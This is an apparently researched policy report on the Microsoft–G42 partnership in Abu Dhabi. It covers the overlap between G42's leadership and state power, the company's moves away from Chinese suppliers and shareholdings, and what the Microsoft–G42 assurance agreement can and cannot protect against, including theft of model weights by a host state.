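# The Microsoft–G42 partnership and AI exposure through state-linked partners

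## Who controls G42, and why does that matter for AI security?

G42 is an AI and cloud computing group based in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a contract that the two companies wrote in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42 is now building a one-gigawatt computing cluster in the UAE for OpenAI. Both American companies therefore rely, in the UAE, on a partner whose chairman is a senior official in the host government.

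### What G42 does and who owns it

G42 is a holding company whose subsidiaries cover most of what an AI business needs, from data centers to finished software. According to *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, G42 runs data centers in the Middle East and elsewhere and built Jais, an Arabic-language model then reputed to be the best of its kind. Other subsidiaries sell AI to particular industries. *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology* (Soliman, 2024) lists AIQ for energy, Bayanat for geographic data analysis and M42 for health care.

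Khazna, which builds data centers and leases them to other companies, is the G42 subsidiary that matters most for AI security. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls Khazna the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE. Its authors visited the country in late 2024 and learned that G42 wanted 10 to 100 times the data center capacity in its agreement with Microsoft, either alone or with more partners. Much of what they learned about G42 came from its own executives, and the UAE embassy suggested some of the meetings.

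Khazna's ownership changed soon after that visit. e&, the state-owned telecommunications company, agreed to sell its 40% stake for $2.2 billion, according to the business publication MEED. In March 2025, Khazna (2025) announced MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI developers and infrastructure, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, as new minority shareholders. G42 kept its majority stake. Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX, two of Khazna's three named owners.

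Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* traces the company to 2018, when it started under Royal Group, Tahnoon's private holding company. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, took a stake in 2020. Silver Lake became the first American investor in 2021, with $800 million, a few months after Mubadala announced a $2 billion investment in a Silver Lake fund. Microsoft invested next, and the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the emirate's press service, describes it as a minority shareholder. G42 rarely publishes figures about its equity, so outsiders cannot easily work out who holds how much, and the board is a better guide to who controls the company.

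The official account of the board's last meeting of 2025 lists seven directors. Tahnoon chairs the board. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala. Jassem Al Zaabi chairs both Abu Dhabi's finance department and e&, and is vice chairman of the central bank. The National (2026) reported in January that he had also become chief executive of L'imad, a new sovereign fund. Peng Xiao is G42's chief executive and still held that post in July 2026, according to *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026). CSIS notes that he gave up his American citizenship for an Emirati one. The other three are Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, Egon Durban, the co-chief executive of Silver Lake, and the American lawyer Martin Edelman. Even if those three voted together, the first four could outvote them.

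### Sheikh Tahnoon's offices

Tahnoon has held the federal post of national security adviser since 2016. He also holds other posts, most of them with the emirate of Abu Dhabi or with companies.

| Office | What it covers | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| National security adviser | Security policy of the UAE | October 2026 |
| Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | Deputy to the president in his role as the emirate's ruler | October 2026 |
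| Chairman, Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council | Abu Dhabi's AI policy, regulation and investment | October 2026 |
| Chairman, Investment Affairs Council | Review of the sovereign funds and the state oil company | June 2026 |
| Chairman, Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | The largest sovereign fund, with about $1 trillion | November 2026 |
| Chairman, MGX | Investment in AI developers and infrastructure | October 2026 |
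| Chairman, G42 | AI, cloud computing and data centers | End of 2025 |
| Chairman, International Holding Company | A conglomerate listed on the stock exchange | January 2026 |

The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) gives both of the first two titles. Press reports of meetings confirm three of the chairmanships: Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس اجتماع مجلس الذكاء الاصطناعي والتكنولوجيا المتقدمة* (2026) for the AI council, Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026) for MGX, and Al-Ittihad's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثاني لمجلس إدارة جهاز أبوظبي للاستثمار* (2026) for ADIA. The Abu Dhabi Media Office is the source for the Investment Affairs Council and G42 chairmanships, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) is the source for International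 Holding Company.

Tahnoon's security and business roles overlap in practice. At the October meeting in The National's report, he discussed possible collaboration with a founder of the investment firm General Catalyst, yet the photo caption gives his security title. The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026) also gives his security title in a caption, although the article covers his review of the funds' quarterly results.

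Tahnoon's position could change. Until January 2026 he also chaired ADQ, a $263 billion fund. Abu Dhabi then folded ADQ into L'imad, whose chairman is the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, and Semafor noted that the announcement did not mention Tahnoon. The ruler assigns such offices and can move them from one relative to another. A developer that signs with G42 is therefore dealing with Tahnoon now and with the ruling family in the longer run.

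### Company, regulator and security service

The president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is also the ruler of Abu Dhabi, and as ruler he issues the emirate's laws without a vote by an elected legislature. In 2024, for example, he created the AI council by law and put it in charge of policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. He appointed Tahnoon as chairman and the crown prince as vice chairman, as the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced. In October 2025 he changed the council's membership by resolution. The Media Office then credited the council with driving AI regulation in the emirate.

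Four of the seven directors named above sit on that council: Tahnoon, Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao. G42's chairman and chief executive therefore help make the rules for G42's own industry. According to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council*, Al Mubarak is also vice chair of MGX, Al Zaabi sits on MGX's board, and another council member, Faisal Al Bannai, chairs the state defense group EDGE.

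Abu Dhabi's money is controlled in a similar way. The Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs approves the emirate's policy on finance, investment and oil and oversees its main investment companies. In June 2026 the Investment Affairs Council, which works under the Supreme Council, reviewed the results of ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and the state oil company. Tahnoon chaired the meeting, so he was reviewing an investor in his own company. Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi also attended.

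G42 also benefits from the state's standing abroad. In October 2026 the company signed initial agreements in Greece on AI infrastructure, government services and smart cities. *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece* (Nagraj, 2026) reported the agreements under a photograph of the crown prince with Emirati and Greek representatives in Athens.

None of this is improper under Abu Dhabi's rules, and overlapping posts do not prove that anyone has misused them. They matter for security because separate control of the company, its regulator and the security service makes it harder for a state to read a customer's records in a data center. Where the three answer to different people, an intelligence service has to bring the company a legal demand or break in. The company's managers, who have customers to lose, may fight the demand in court, and a regulator with its own chain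 of command can punish a company that hands over too much. These checks sometimes fail in democracies, as Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance showed in 2013, but each gives somebody a reason and a right to refuse, and each tends to leave a written record.

In Abu Dhabi, Tahnoon could both make the same request and decide how to answer it. He may want the records as national security adviser, and as chairman of G42 he has authority over the company that may be able to access them. He also heads the AI council, which would set the local rules on the matter. An employee who objected would have few people to turn to inside the country who do not also answer to the ruling family. The remaining checks are mostly foreign: the American directors, Microsoft's contract, and the United States government, which decides whether advanced chips may go to the UAE.

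Two points limit this concern. First, any host government can send police into a building, whoever owns it, so part of the danger exists without any partner. Second, Tahnoon would himself bear the consequences of getting caught, since G42 and MGX have staked their growth on American chips and American partners. In a state with many separate agencies, a spy service can steal a company's secrets and leave the trade ministry to deal with the consequences. One Emirati strategist quoted in the CSIS report said that in AI the country had put "all our eggs in one basket" with the United States. This gives Tahnoon a reason for restraint, but only if a theft is likely to be discovered, and an owner who controls the building has some control over that.

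### What a host state might want

The *host state* is the country where a foreign company keeps a data center or staff, here the UAE. *Host-state access* means any lawful or covert way for that state to obtain a developer's models, data or chips, or to become able to interfere with them. A *state-linked partner* is a local company that owns, builds, runs or sells a developer's infrastructure and whose controllers also hold state power. G42 meets every part of this definition that can be checked against its board and the table above. If a developer uses G42's buildings, the people who control them also hold state power over the developer.

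Host-state access can have three quite different objects, and a safeguard for one may do nothing for the others.

The most valuable thing to steal from an AI data center is a copy of the *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Chips need the weights in memory to run the model, so a developer that serves its model from Abu Dhabi has to send the weights there. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The developer may not notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. The thief can then run the model without the developer, who cannot see how people use that copy, close their accounts or withdraw a dangerous version. The thief can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. No later agreement can reliably undo the theft, because nobody can prove that every copy has been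 deleted.

A security service might care more about the *data and queries of users*: what people type, the files they upload, the answers they receive and the account details that identify them. A record of what ministries, companies, journalists or dissidents asked is itself intelligence, and collecting it does not require the model's weights. Collecting it can also be legal, if local law obliges a company to hand over records. The harm falls first on the users. A developer that discovers the leak can protect future conversations, but not those the state has already read.

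The third object is *control over computing capacity*, which a state can exploit without obtaining any of the developer's secrets. Advanced AI chips are scarce, and the United States restricts their export. A state with influence over a cluster could run its own work on it, let someone else do so, or use the power supply or network to slow or cut off the developer in a dispute. CSIS points out that people can use chips remotely, so the wrong user can get computing power without anyone moving a chip. This kind of diversion ends when someone detects and stops it, so it is less lasting than the loss of weights. But the two reinforce each other, because stolen weights are of little use to a state without enough chips to run them on, and the UAE is acquiring a great many chips.

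The issue is how the security risk changes when the developer's local partner and the host state answer to the same person. To isolate the partner's effect, we can compare a G42 data center in Abu Dhabi with one in the same city that the American developer built, owns and staffs itself. A comparison with a Microsoft data center in Virginia would mix the effect of the partner with the effect of the country. The Emirati state could try to reach the models, data and chips in either Abu Dhabi data center, so the partner adds risk to the extent that it makes such an attempt easier, harder to detect or more tempting.

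## Did G42 cut its ties with Chinese companies?

Until 2023, G42 ran its data centers partly on Chinese equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it agreed to distance itself from China. By most accounts it has since removed the equipment, but the shares went to another company in Sheikh Tahnoon's business group. This matters even to developers who aren't particularly worried about China, because it is probably the fullest public record of how Tahnoon's companies handle commitments to the US government.

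### The Chinese partners and the American warnings

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications and computing equipment, supplied G42 with servers and other data center hardware. The United States restricts trade with Huawei because American officials believe it has close ties to the Chinese state and military, which Huawei denies. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) also lists G42's ties to BGI Genomics, a Chinese biotechnology company, and its $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Much of G42's work with Chinese companies was AI research.

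In 2023 the CIA sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether the United States could trust G42 with advanced technology. He worked under diplomatic cover and investigated the company's leaders, partners and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of July 2026. The CIA also wrote a classified profile of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. CIA director William Burns and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were among the officials who pressed the Emiratis about G42's Chinese ties, and the administration raised the possibility of sanctions.

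The New York Times made these talks public on November 27, 2023. American officials feared that advanced technology would reach China through G42. Intelligence reports also warned that the Chinese government could obtain the genetic data of millions of people, including Americans, through G42's partnerships. The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner* describes these as warnings and mentions no proven leak. A G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied that the company had been talking to Microsoft since late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure and was already moving away from an older supplier of Chinese hardware.

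In December 2023, Peng Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out Huawei hardware and buy from American suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. He also gave a commercial reason, saying that the Chinese companies did not lead the field in AI.

The promise did not satisfy Congress. On January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Raimondo asking her to consider G42 and 13 affiliates and subsidiaries for the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members cannot receive American technology without a government license. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) accuses Xiao of belonging to a network of companies that support the Chinese military. The committee based this accusation on documents it had reviewed. The letter also warns that China could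 steal technology from G42's American partners, including Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI.

G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military. *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties* (Cabral, 2024) quotes the company as saying that its strategy since 2022 had been to align with its American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. In the same statement, G42 acknowledged partnerships with some Chinese entities and called them standard practice. G42 was still winding down its dealings with Huawei in December 2023, though a strategy adopted in 2022 could take time to carry out. The Commerce Department did not blacklist G42, and in November 2025 it approved a sale of advanced Nvidia chips to the company.

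### What happened to the Huawei equipment

A G42 representative told CSIS researchers who visited in late 2024 that the company had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware. A G42 representative admitted to CSIS that the real cost was lower because much of the equipment had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had visited G42's facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed and thrown away.

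Both companies wanted export licenses for American chips, so neither is a neutral source. Some support comes from Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, who toured G42's headquarters and came away satisfied, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, another summary of the Journal's investigation. A headquarters tour is much less thorough than an inspection of every server room, and none of these accounts lists the sites that G42 cleared. Still, the accounts agree, and it would be hard to hide racks of Huawei servers from Microsoft engineers working in the same building.

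Gannon's role makes the American assessment harder to interpret. According to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, as intelligence turned up possible problems with G42's Chinese links, he quietly gave Emirati officials hints so that they could fix the problems. This probably led to faster fixes, but it also weakened the American check on G42, because a company that learns what an intelligence service has noticed can work out what the service has missed. Gannon has since left the CIA and now helps connect American companies with Emirati officials. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that G42 used his hints to hide anything.

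Removing the equipment closed one route into G42's data centers. A company that makes servers or network equipment usually writes the built-in software and supplies the updates, and it may send engineers to do repairs. If the Chinese government could compel Huawei to help, Chinese intelligence could get in through any of these. Chinese customers could still rent computing power remotely, and people with Chinese connections could still work in the building, which is why the American license for Microsoft's chips also barred certain personnel.

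CSIS also wondered whether the Chinese and Emirati governments had reached a quiet understanding, because China has punished other countries for removing its technology but made no public complaint about G42. That is possible, but China also had a simpler reason to stay silent, since Huawei was still doing business with other Emirati companies and had contracts to protect.

### Where the Chinese shares went

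G42's accounts of its share sales are hard to reconcile. A senior representative told CSIS that the company had given up its passive stakes in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware companies, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. Confino still described G42 as a ByteDance shareholder on December 7. In February 2024, the company's $10 billion investment arm, 42XFund, told the Financial Times that it had divested from all its investments in China. Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reported that Gallagher said he was glad to see the divestment.

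Five months later, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over managing 42XFund. The fund still had stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, according to people familiar with the matter. If G42 handed over the fund with the shares still in it, G42 could truthfully say that it no longer held them, even though the fund still did. Lunate declined to comment, and the fund did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

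The Chinese shares moved from one part of Tahnoon's business group to another, since Lunate and G42 both belong to it. Bloomberg described Lunate as a unit of International Holding Company, whose majority owner is Royal Group, G42's parent. InvestmentNews' *Abu Dhabi royal launches $50B global investment fund* gives a slightly different structure, in which senior managers and Chimera, an investment company in Tahnoon's group, own Lunate.

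Lunate calls itself independent. In January 2026 it appointed Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, who had spent the previous seven years running Tahnoon's former fund, ADQ, as executive chairman (TradeArabia, *Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi named Lunate Executive Chairman and Managing Partner*). Lunate's managers may well choose its investments without asking Tahnoon, but hiring a new head from Tahnoon's circle makes their independence harder to believe.

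It is unclear whether the transfer broke a promise, because nobody has published what G42 promised. Bloomberg described a secret deal in 2023 between G42 and the Biden administration, but could not establish what G42 had agreed to do with its Chinese assets. CSIS concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment. A divestment in the ordinary sense would have required a sale to somebody outside Tahnoon's control.

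CSIS also noted that Lunate offers a fund that tracks Chinese shares, including Alibaba and Xiaomi. This is weak evidence of continuing ties, since investors all over the world hold such funds.

The shares are less dangerous to a developer than the servers were, because owning part of ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to a data center in Abu Dhabi. But Tahnoon's group still makes money when these Chinese companies do well, and he still has reasons to stay on good terms with them. He also chairs G42, which decides who may use its chips, within whatever limits American rules and contracts set.

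Washington made a demand of one company, and the group met it by transferring the asset to another. A contract that binds only G42 may therefore leave Royal Group, International Holding Company, Lunate and MGX free to do what G42 has promised not to do.

### The report about missile technology

On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times published a more serious allegation. It reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had provided technology to Huawei, and that China's military had used this technology to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. Two of the newspaper's sources said the technology included software for optimizing a missile's flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American officials believed the longer range would give Chinese fighter jets more time to target American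 ones in a war over Taiwan.

G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and questioned the motives of the sources. Several important points remain open:

- **Knowledge.** American officials disagreed about whether G42 knew that the technology would help the Chinese military.
- **Legality.** The UAE may not have broken any law.
- **The technology itself.** No public account identifies the software precisely. G42 had expanded into satellites, aeronautics and geographic data, as The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) noted, and software from such fields can have both civilian and military uses.

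*American National Security For Sale*, a 2026 report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, goes further than the evidence by describing what G42 provided as American technology. Neither Middle East Eye nor The Week describes it that way in their accounts of the Financial Times article. The difference matters because passing on restricted American technology could violate export law, while selling G42's own software might not.

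The Biden administration took the intelligence seriously, though it could have been wrong to do so. It sent senior officials to tell Tahnoon that the UAE had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry, and Raimondo reportedly warned the Emiratis that a single violation would end cooperation. Outsiders can't check the allegation or the denial because the intelligence is still classified and the sources are anonymous. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favors tighter controls, also called G42's involvement unconfirmed in its brief *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025). The brief asked for a further intelligence review and suggested that the US government consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE in the meantime.

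The agencies learned of the transfer before G42 promised to drop its Chinese suppliers, so the allegation, even if true, does not show that G42 broke that promise. But it shows how little a developer can learn about a partner from public sources. OpenAI began working with G42 in October 2023, and Microsoft invested six months later, after consulting the American government. Microsoft may have heard about the intelligence before it invested, but the public did not learn of it until 2025. A developer that investigated G42 in 2023 through company records and press reports would have found the Huawei servers and the ByteDance shares, but no information about missiles.

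### Did Microsoft's arrival lower the risk?

Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser who had raised concerns about G42 with officials in Abu Dhabi, defended the Microsoft deal at the Council on Foreign Relations on June 24, 2024. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that he called the partnership a "positive development" because the United States wants trustworthy digital infrastructure in countries where it has a large military or economic presence, and Microsoft offered the UAE an alternative to Huawei.

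The UAE fits his description. A US Air Force unit operates from Al Dhafra air base, about 20 miles from Abu Dhabi, and Huawei equipment in the country's main AI company would have been uncomfortably close to the base. Supporters of the deal added that if the United States shut the UAE out, it would turn to China.

The timing supports Chhabra's argument. G42 began discussing new infrastructure with Microsoft in late 2022, so it was already considering an American replacement when it gave up Huawei. According to FDD, the Biden administration also blocked Microsoft from investing until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks. The prospect of American technology and money seems to have persuaded G42 to drop Huawei, which warnings alone might not have done.

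Huawei has since tried to win the business back. It was a top sponsor of the UAE's main technology fair in October 2024, and a senior Microsoft representative told CSIS that Huawei was using Washington's slow chip approvals to argue that the United States was an unreliable supplier. Microsoft competes with Huawei and has an interest in faster approvals, but an official in the Emirati foreign ministry also described heavy Chinese pressure.

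But Microsoft displaced Huawei only at G42. The telecommunications company e& launched a cloud computing platform with Huawei in 2022. In February 2024, the same month that 42XFund announced its complete exit from China, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered data centers. At the time, e& still owned part of Khazna, which builds Microsoft's data centers, and the chairman of e& sits on G42's board. Huawei therefore kept a large customer with close ties to G42, although this does not mean that Microsoft's server rooms contain Huawei equipment.

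Emirati officials were fairly open about these limits. One told CSIS that decoupling from China was necessary in an "isolated part of our economy," meaning sensitive technology, while another called complete decoupling "anathema." They chose the United States in AI mainly because they thought it was ahead, and they could reconsider if that changed.

A Microsoft executive argued that the UAE would soon find it too difficult to switch back, because moving between cloud systems is expensive. CSIS was skeptical, and G42's own plans support that skepticism. G42 wants its customers to be able to run their work on chips from several suppliers without noticing the difference, which would also make it easier for G42 to change suppliers.

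Washington has also given up some of the leverage that Chhabra's argument depended on. On July 14, 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on advanced AI chip exports to the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out that earlier limits on remote access from China were conditions of the export licenses, and lapsed when the UAE no longer needed licenses. The UAE offered no visible concession on its relationship with China in return. Microsoft still has the assurance agreement that came with its investment, but unless the American government restores the controls, it can no longer threaten to refuse the next license.

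Nothing published in 2026 suggests that Huawei equipment has returned to G42's data centers. In their report, the Senate Democrats accuse G42 of trying to obscure its Chinese ties, but they base the accusation on Bloomberg's 2024 story about Lunate. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, the Journal's investigation found that the CIA's work had eased American suspicions of G42.

Other parts of the Emirati state are still working with China on AI. In October 2026, Abu Dhabi's health department finished its first health and life sciences mission there, with 32 meetings and site visits in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The press release *Abu Dhabi Health Delegation Concludes Inaugural Visit to China* (2026) lists AI and precision medicine as areas of cooperation. The trip doesn't break G42's promises, because the health department is a regulator and didn't make them. The military links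 are more worrying. The Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024, and Middle East Eye reported that American intelligence had found Chinese military personnel at a base in Abu Dhabi, though it was unclear whether they were still there.

These state ties matter because the Emirati government could obtain a model and choose to share it with China, and removing Chinese servers would not prevent that. Chhabra was comparing two suppliers for G42, and Microsoft was very likely the safer one for Washington. But for American developers, the partnership brings a greater risk of theft, because it is moving their models into buildings that Tahnoon's companies control. A G42 that still ran on Huawei servers would have held few American models worth stealing.

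## What did Microsoft and G42 agree, and who can enforce it?

In April 2024, along with its investment, Microsoft signed a contract in which G42 promised to protect American technology. The companies called it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA), although no government is a party to it. If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can claim money through private arbitration in London. This gives G42 a good reason to supervise its customers and staff. The contract offers much less protection against the Emirati state, which promised nothing in it and could keep a stolen model however much G42 paid.

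### What each company received

Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42 but did not give the stake's size in its announcement. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers and to expand together in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out that Microsoft would get much of its investment back as G42 paid for Azure.

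In return, G42 could sell Microsoft services that run on advanced AI chips, and could use computing power in a Microsoft data center in the UAE. These terms come from Deccan Herald's *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a reprint of a New York Times report. G42 did not receive any chips or models of its own, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who helped broker the deal, said the agreement did not authorize their transfer.

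The companies left such transfers to a second phase, which they had not yet negotiated. In May 2024 Smith told Reuters that this phase could include the export of model weights and had no firm timeline, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*. The phase would also need the Commerce Department's approval. Smith called the provisions for that approval "informal" and said it was pretty clear whether Raimondo approved of something. She left office eight months later, so any such understanding may not have lasted long.

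The move to Azure gives Microsoft leverage over G42, because Microsoft could disrupt much of G42's business by suspending the service. But the Emirati state now relies on Azure too. Core42, a G42 subsidiary, sells a "sovereign" version with extra controls that keep customers compliant with Emirati data rules. First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest bank, agreed to use it in 2024. In March 2025, with Sheikh Tahnoon attending, Abu Dhabi's government signed a multi-year contract with Microsoft and Core42 for its own sovereign cloud (Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, 2025). If Microsoft cut off G42, it might also cut off government offices in the country that hosts Microsoft's data centers.

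### The stalled project in Kenya

The companies announced an early joint project in May 2024, during Kenyan President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. They planned a $1 billion data center in Kenya that would run on geothermal power and provide Azure services to East Africa.

The project has stalled. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), the two companies wanted Kenya's government to promise to buy a set amount of computing capacity every year. The talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. Quartz (2026) reported that John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's information ministry, said the project was still active and discussions had not ended.

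The size of the data center was also a problem. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the national investment agency, said that it would have started at 100 megawatts and grown to 1,000, in a country that produces about 3,000. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) quotes Okoth as saying that it would have taken more than half of Kenya's power. By Okoth's own figures, the share would have been about a third, which is still a very large load for a single site. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, September 2026) called the data center Microsoft's most stalled African project.

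If the companies build it, developers will have to consider two governments. Kenya would host it and has its own police and courts, and the Emirati state might gain access through G42. The same would apply in Turkey and Egypt, which Microsoft executives named as other places where the companies might want to send sensitive technology. Microsoft has said that the IGAA covers the companies' joint infrastructure abroad, but the agreement cannot bind the Kenyan or Emirati government.

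### What the assurance agreement covers

Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders rely on short official descriptions and interviews from 2024. In a November 2025 post about its spending in the UAE, Microsoft wrote that the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI, and checks on customers. The Abu Dhabi Media Office gives a similar list but leaves out physical security and customer checks.

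The official descriptions do not name a security standard. When the CSIS researchers toured a data center that G42 and Microsoft share, representatives of both companies told them that its controls matched those of a typical commercial site in the United States. The researchers found no evidence against this, but they doubted that ordinary commercial security would be enough against a determined state, whether the data center was in the UAE or the United States. Smith also told Reuters that Microsoft was considering a separate locked area for AI chips and weights, which he called a "vault within a vault."

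In March 2024, shortly before the deal, a US government review board sharply criticized Microsoft's security over a hack in which Chinese attackers reached the data of senior American officials. Smith defended the agreement by saying that Washington wanted "a trusted US company" to guard the most important technology. It is reasonable to trust Microsoft more than G42, but that does not mean Microsoft can protect the technology well against states.

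The export control terms require G42 to comply with American regulations as they change. This was useful in 2024, when the United States had no rule restricting the export of AI models but Congress was considering one, because G42 would have had to follow any new rule without signing a new contract. But the requirement also weakens when the United States relaxes its rules, as it did for chips in July 2026.

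Other terms do not depend on regulation. According to the New York Times, G42 must ask permission before it shares the technology with other governments or militaries, and it may not use the technology for surveillance. "Other governments" may not include the Emirati government, which is already a customer. G42's chairman also runs the country's security policy, so the effect of the surveillance ban depends heavily on how the contract defines surveillance and who decides whether a particular police or intelligence system counts, neither of which is publicly known.

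The data protection terms are harder to judge, because they promise to meet American standards and in 2024 the United States had no general federal privacy law. The responsible AI terms are even vaguer. In February 2025 Microsoft, G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi set up a foundation for research on responsible AI, but Microsoft does not describe it as having any power to inspect G42.

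The requirements for checking customers, known as "know your customer" rules, are more concrete. G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and may not let Chinese firms use it to train AI models. American regulators had proposed a similar rule for cloud companies but had not yet adopted it, so the contract went further than the law on this point.

Customer checks depend on accurate information about the customer. A Chinese developer could set up a company in Dubai under a local name, and G42 would have to trace the owners to find the connection. The ban Microsoft described to Reuters also covers only training, so a Chinese firm running an existing model, for example to process intelligence or write software, might not breach it unless the unpublished text goes further.

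### How Microsoft would enforce it

Suppose G42 rents computing power to a Dubai company that turns out to belong to a Chinese AI developer, and the developer uses it to train a model. Microsoft would first have to discover this. It has the right to audit G42's use of its technology, and it might notice unusual activity if the training ran on Azure. It could then impose a financial penalty on G42, but neither company has disclosed how large the penalties are or whether they increase with the harm done.

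If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft could take the dispute to arbitration in London, where private judges would make a decision that both sides had agreed in advance to accept. Microsoft told Reuters that this would spare it from going through the UAE's legal system. That is an advantage because G42's chairman is the brother of the UAE's president.

If Microsoft won in arbitration and G42 did not pay, Microsoft could ask courts in other countries to seize G42's property there, such as bank accounts, equipment and shares in foreign subsidiaries. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with a few exceptions. G42 is trying to expand abroad, so it would have a strong reason to pay before its property was seized.

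In this example the contract would probably work. Microsoft could close the account and stop the training, and G42 would lose money and some of its reputation in Washington. The Chinese developer might keep a partly trained model, but it would lose the computing power it needed to finish.

### Where enforcement could fail

The contract is much weaker against a theft of model weights. An audit of G42's customers would not reveal a copy that somebody took from a server, and Microsoft cannot claim a penalty for a theft it does not know about. Even if Microsoft found out, arbitration over a large commercial dispute often takes more than a year, and the thief could use the model the whole time. An order to delete the copies would not help much, since nobody could verify that they were all deleted.

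A large enough penalty might still deter a theft. A few million dollars would hardly affect the decisions of Tahnoon, whom CSIS described as the head of a sovereign wealth empire reportedly worth $1.5 trillion. But if English law governs the contract, which neither company has said, arbitrators should refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Microsoft could argue that its interest in a leading AI model justifies a very large sum.

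A more basic problem is that the Emirati state is not a party to the contract. If its intelligence officers broke into a data center without G42's help, G42 might not have breached the contract, provided it had kept the security measures it promised. Microsoft could not bring a claim against the state under the contract, and foreign courts generally protect a government's property from seizure.

The state might be able to order G42 to disclose information instead of breaking in to get it. Many commercial contracts allow a company to disclose information when the law requires it. If the IGAA has such an exception, an Emirati order could permit a disclosure that would otherwise be a breach, and Tahnoon's relatives and colleagues would be among the people able to issue one. If it has no exception, G42 would have to choose between disobeying its own government and paying Microsoft, and it would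 probably pay. For a developer, whether the IGAA has this exception is the most important thing the public doesn't know about its text.

Microsoft could also have trouble collecting an award from G42. Much of G42's property is in the UAE, whose courts Microsoft was hoping to avoid. Before an award, Tahnoon's group could move G42's valuable foreign assets to another of its companies, as it did with the management of 42XFund's Chinese shares, which it moved to Lunate. Courts can freeze assets and sometimes reverse such transfers, but Microsoft would first have to notice the transfers. Nothing suggests that G42 has planned this.

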